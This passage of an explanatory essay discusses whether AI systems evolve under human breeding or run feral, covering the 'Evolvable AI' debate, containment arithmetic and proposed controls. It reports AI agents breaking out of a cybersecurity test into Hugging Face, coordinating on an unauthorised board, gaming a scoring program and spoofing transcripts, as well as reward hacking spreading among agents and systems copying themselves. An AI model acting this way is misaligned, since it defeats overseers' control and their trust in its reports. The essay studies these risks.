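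They also expect it to evolve faster than living things, because an AI system could pass on what it has learned and search the internet for useful code instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

Their most distinctive argument is about containment. Any measure that removes most copies of an evolving system, but not all of them, favours the copies that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system are running without permission, and 10 of them have a heritable trait that helps them hide. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. The survivors then multiply back to 1,000, both kinds at the same rate, and the clean-up happens again:

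| Clean-up | Hidden copies beforehand | Share of all copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 98.5% |
| Second | 336 | 82.6% |
| Third | 962 | 51.9% |

No copy got any better at hiding. The clean-ups simply left more of the hidden ones.

The example shows that Müller and colleagues go too far in concluding that control has to be 100% effective. Hidden copies will also die out if they can't double their numbers between clean-ups. Vaccination wiped out smallpox without ever protecting everyone, but Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated.

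Most of the controls they propose target replication and inheritance. A person would have to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself. Developers would track and review adapters (small sets of parameters added to a model) and merges (combinations of several models), because both can pass on traits. Routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. Regulators would require licences, audits and staged releases. According to the institute's announcement, human control over reproduction must be centralised and complete. That is no longer possible for models whose parameters are already public, because anyone can copy them.

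### Competition as the selector

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had already made an evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). In later lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) repeats the argument, reasoning that because natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in the development of AI, future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

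This could happen without any AI escaping. Companies and governments would select the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and Hendrycks expects those agents to be deceptive and to seek power. Their separate choices would spread these traits, even though nobody would have chosen that overall result.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but note that dog breeding does too. Hendrycks's evidence for selfishness comes from wild species, whose reproduction nobody controls. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and they often kill aggressive ones or prevent them from breeding. Whether AI will become selfish therefore also depends on who controls its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich call AI "domesticated" while people control its reproduction,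 and "feral" if it starts copying itself without supervision.

Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed AI for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting. But they argue that a competitive market need not favour dangerous AI. Competition has made flying safer because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards, and an airline with a bad record can go out of business. They admit that AI has far more uses than aviation and is much harder to understand. The comparison is weaker still because a customer may never find out that an AI agent cheated on a task, whereas everyone notices a plane crash.

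They agree with Hendrycks on one point, that if AI systems competed for survival over many generations without supervision, the systems would probably come to resist being switched off.

### Who does the selecting

Boudry also answered *Evolvable AI* in a short commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a reply from Müller and colleagues. Boudry explains in *What Does AI Want?* that the commentary condenses an earlier essay that goes through their arguments in detail.

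Müller and colleagues objected that the comparison with domestication assumes someone is in charge. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, thousands of users copy and modify the model for their own purposes. Even if the developer selected for docility, a social media platform may select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal may select for attacks.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without any central plan. Different people also bred dogs in different directions, so a variety of selectors may make it less likely that all AI turns out selfish. If a criminal breeds AI for attacks, Boudry blames the criminal's intentions for the harm, as he blames tobacco companies for the harm from cigarettes.

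He is right that this isn't blind selection, but it can still harm people. His answer also works less well when nobody looks at what is being selected. Suppose a platform automatically promotes whichever chatbot keeps users talking longest. The winner might manipulate lonely people without anyone intending or even noticing it. Darwin called a similar process in farming "unconscious selection", and Boudry and Friederich place it between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

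### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers have selected animals for milk, meat or wool, none of which helps an animal escape, but developers select AI for its ability to solve problems, which might help it do so. Müller and colleagues therefore expect breeding AI to weaken the breeder's control, whereas breeding animals mostly strengthened it. Steven Novella makes the related point in *Evolving AI* (The NESS, 2026) that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

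Boudry uses chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and programs that beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than earlier ones. In his view, a desire to survive or dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

A chess program shows that skill doesn't by itself produce ambition. But the program is easy to control mainly because it can only choose moves. An agent that runs commands on a computer can cause trouble in many more ways, and it can do so while pursuing its assigned task, without any wish to survive. Control therefore depends on what the selected ability lets a system do, as well as on what it makes the system want.

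### Deception and outward behaviour

*Evolvable AI* also argues that AI systems already deceive people well enough to undermine selection, because breeders can't favour safe systems if they can't tell which ones are safe. Boudry thinks this misreads language models, which have learned from human writing and so write like a rogue AI when placed in a story about one. He adds that deception in nature benefits the deceiver's genes. A moth whose wings fool predators leaves more offspring, but a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

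That is doubtful, because developers choose which versions to release partly by their scores, and a version that cheats on a test without being caught has a better chance of release. Boudry replies that developers retrain models that deceive, which makes deception a disadvantage, but this applies only to the deception they catch. In Ofria's experiment with self-copying programs, a test that removed fast programs failed to remove those that slowed down only during the test.

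Boudry and Friederich raise the more difficult objection that an agent that hides its selfishness to pass selection must already be selfish, so selection doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations while developers failed to stop it.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training, and that such systems might use it to gain the ability to copy themselves. They thereby concede that evolution may not be the cause of present deception, but their answer about risk is fair.

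*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a formal model that defines alignment by behaviour and its effect on reproduction. The model therefore doesn't depend on AI systems' motives or require them to think about survival. It can't yet be used to determine how great the risk is, because the quantities it depends on are difficult to estimate.

The reply also argues that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare disasters. Boudry accepts this but doesn't find it new, since dog breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Breeding did sometimes go wrong, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

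The scale of use makes AI a harder case. A system that fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 trials without a failure. If people then use it 10 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Every copy of a model also has the same fault from the first day, whereas a bad potato harms the people who eat that crop. Thompson and Layzell could rule out one kind of late failure in the evolved circuit only because they understood part of how it worked.

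### The Darwin Gödel Machine as a test case

*Evolvable AI* calls the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees because people chose the programming tests that determined which agents reproduced, and no agent copied itself outside the experiment.

Boudry is right about the original system, but his description is less accurate for the hyperagents that could edit the rule for choosing parents. If domestication means control over reproduction, an agent that rewrites this rule has taken some of that control from the breeder.

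In 2025, Boudry and Friederich suggested that a very intelligent AI would direct its own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. They may well be right, but people would then no longer choose which traits AI evolves.

### How certain people need to be before they act

Neither side claims that AI is already evolving in the wild. According to The Brighter Side, *Evolvable AI* accepted that known agents could not yet fully replicate themselves and that people still maintain the computers these agents run on. Three months later, the reply cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, or by breaking into other computers. Müller and colleagues say this ability did not evolve but could allow a shift to the ecosystem scenario.

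They invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. Fear of nuclear power led countries to burn more coal and gas, and the resulting air pollution killed tens of thousands of people. But he accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk may justify a stricter rule.

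Szathmáry and Boudry disagree more about what would follow an escape. Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI could replace people or dominate them. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AI hunts down feral AI. He observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions an exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but thinks feral AI would face more capable opponents than those animals did.

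Both sides still support banning the release of self-replicating AI agents. Other readers have doubted the paper's largest claim. Rob Brooks writes in *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) that growing complexity and teamwork among AI agents resemble a major transition, but that such trends also occur in ordinary evolution.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings for 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, communicated on an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test,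 and they then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scoring program worked.

By Boudry and Friederich's definition, these agents were domesticated. OpenAI had started them, and in Greenblatt's summary none of them makes copies of itself. They cooperated, but they also differed in ways that selection could have acted on. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes one that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. But neither joining nor refusing is known to have given an agent more successors. If OpenAI uses the incident to train later models, the company will decide which behaviour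 to reward.

The cheats and messages developed more like a technique spreading among people than like a species evolving. Agents posted ideas, others adopted and developed them, and ideas that seemed to work were more likely to spread. The process took days and required no new generation of agents.

The incident therefore supports Boudry on evolution but undermines the reassurance he draws from it. The agents' goal was apparently to understand a test, not to survive, and people still lost control of them. Novella had doubted that a sandbox would be enough, because a deceptive system might persuade people to release it. The 1,200 sandboxes failed in a simpler way, by not keeping the agents apart. The incident also bears on the argument about outward behaviour, since 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined were spoofed, so a breeder who relies on such records may be judging behaviour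 that never happened.

### Cheating that spreads by example

The spread of behaviour is easier to separate from the reproduction of agents in an experiment than in an accident. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Only code that broke the rules could pass that test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed it or report the fault. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, and the models' parameters never changed.

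Agents rarely cheated if they saw only honest work by their teammates, but 94% of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted went on to cheat. Cheating spread much less when the system rejected the cheat, but it still spread. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after this, and 30% did three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

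Agents' behaviour varied, and they copied one another, copying accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. Cheating spread quickly, but the results show much less inheritance, which evolution also needs. When agents moved on to another problem without starting a new conversation, 70% of those who had earlier seen a successful cheat broke the rules again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figure was 39%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

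This case fits neither side's view well. People chose the models, started the agents and set the tasks, so this was breeding. But a breeder who removes an aggressive dog also removes its genes, whereas the cheat that the reviewer rejected stayed where other agents could learn from it. Controlling which agents run is not enough to control which habits spread among them.

The breeder's choices still mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. With another model, warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results can't show how often such cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

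### What an ecosystem would look like

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until someone turns it into measurements. They would check whether a system can create new copies of itself, whether changes persist in those copies, what produces the changes, what selects among them, and what the system can reach, such as cloud computers or robots. The answers differ a good deal between the cases here:

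| Case | What multiplied | What decided which versions spread |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Whole programs | Their own success at copying themselves |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents' code | Mainly scores on tests that people chose |
| Hugging Face break-in | Ideas for cheating | Probably whether they seemed to work |
| Vaid's networks | Examples of cheating | Whether neighbours copied them |

Tierra was the only one of these systems in which programs multiplied without a person or a scoring program choosing among them. The clearest sign of a similar change in AI would be copies that nobody ordered, that run on computers they obtained themselves, and that keep making copies after people shut down the original. As far as is publicly known, nobody has found such a population outside a test.

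A single AI system that copied itself across the internet would be dangerous, but copying alone would not mean it was evolving. Ray made the same distinction about the computer viruses of his time, which could replicate but not evolve. To conclude that the system was evolving, investigators would also need to find that the copies differed, that they passed on their differences, and that some kinds were becoming more common without anyone selecting them.

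Trying to remove the copies would be a further test. If a second clean-up with the same tools removed a smaller share than the first, and the survivors' descendants were also harder to remove, the likely explanation would be selection for evasion. Defenders would have to rule out simpler explanations, such as a criminal improving the copies by hand.

Tierra suggests that if AI kept spreading while losing abilities people want, that would be another sign that it was evolving outside human control. Tierra's programs shrank from 80 instructions to 22 because shorter programs copied themselves faster. AI agents that lived by copying themselves would gain nothing from doing useful work unless people gave them computing power in return. Over many generations, they would tend to lose the abilities people had wanted and keep the ones that helped them spread. People would stop using a bred system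 if it became useless to them.

Rana and Singh would ban agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They also want developers to record where each version's instructions, memory, tools and parameters came from. An investigator could use these records to check whether a person had approved each step between an agent and its ancestors. Feral copies would come with no records, so investigators would have to work out the family tree from the copies themselves, as virologists do from viral genomes.
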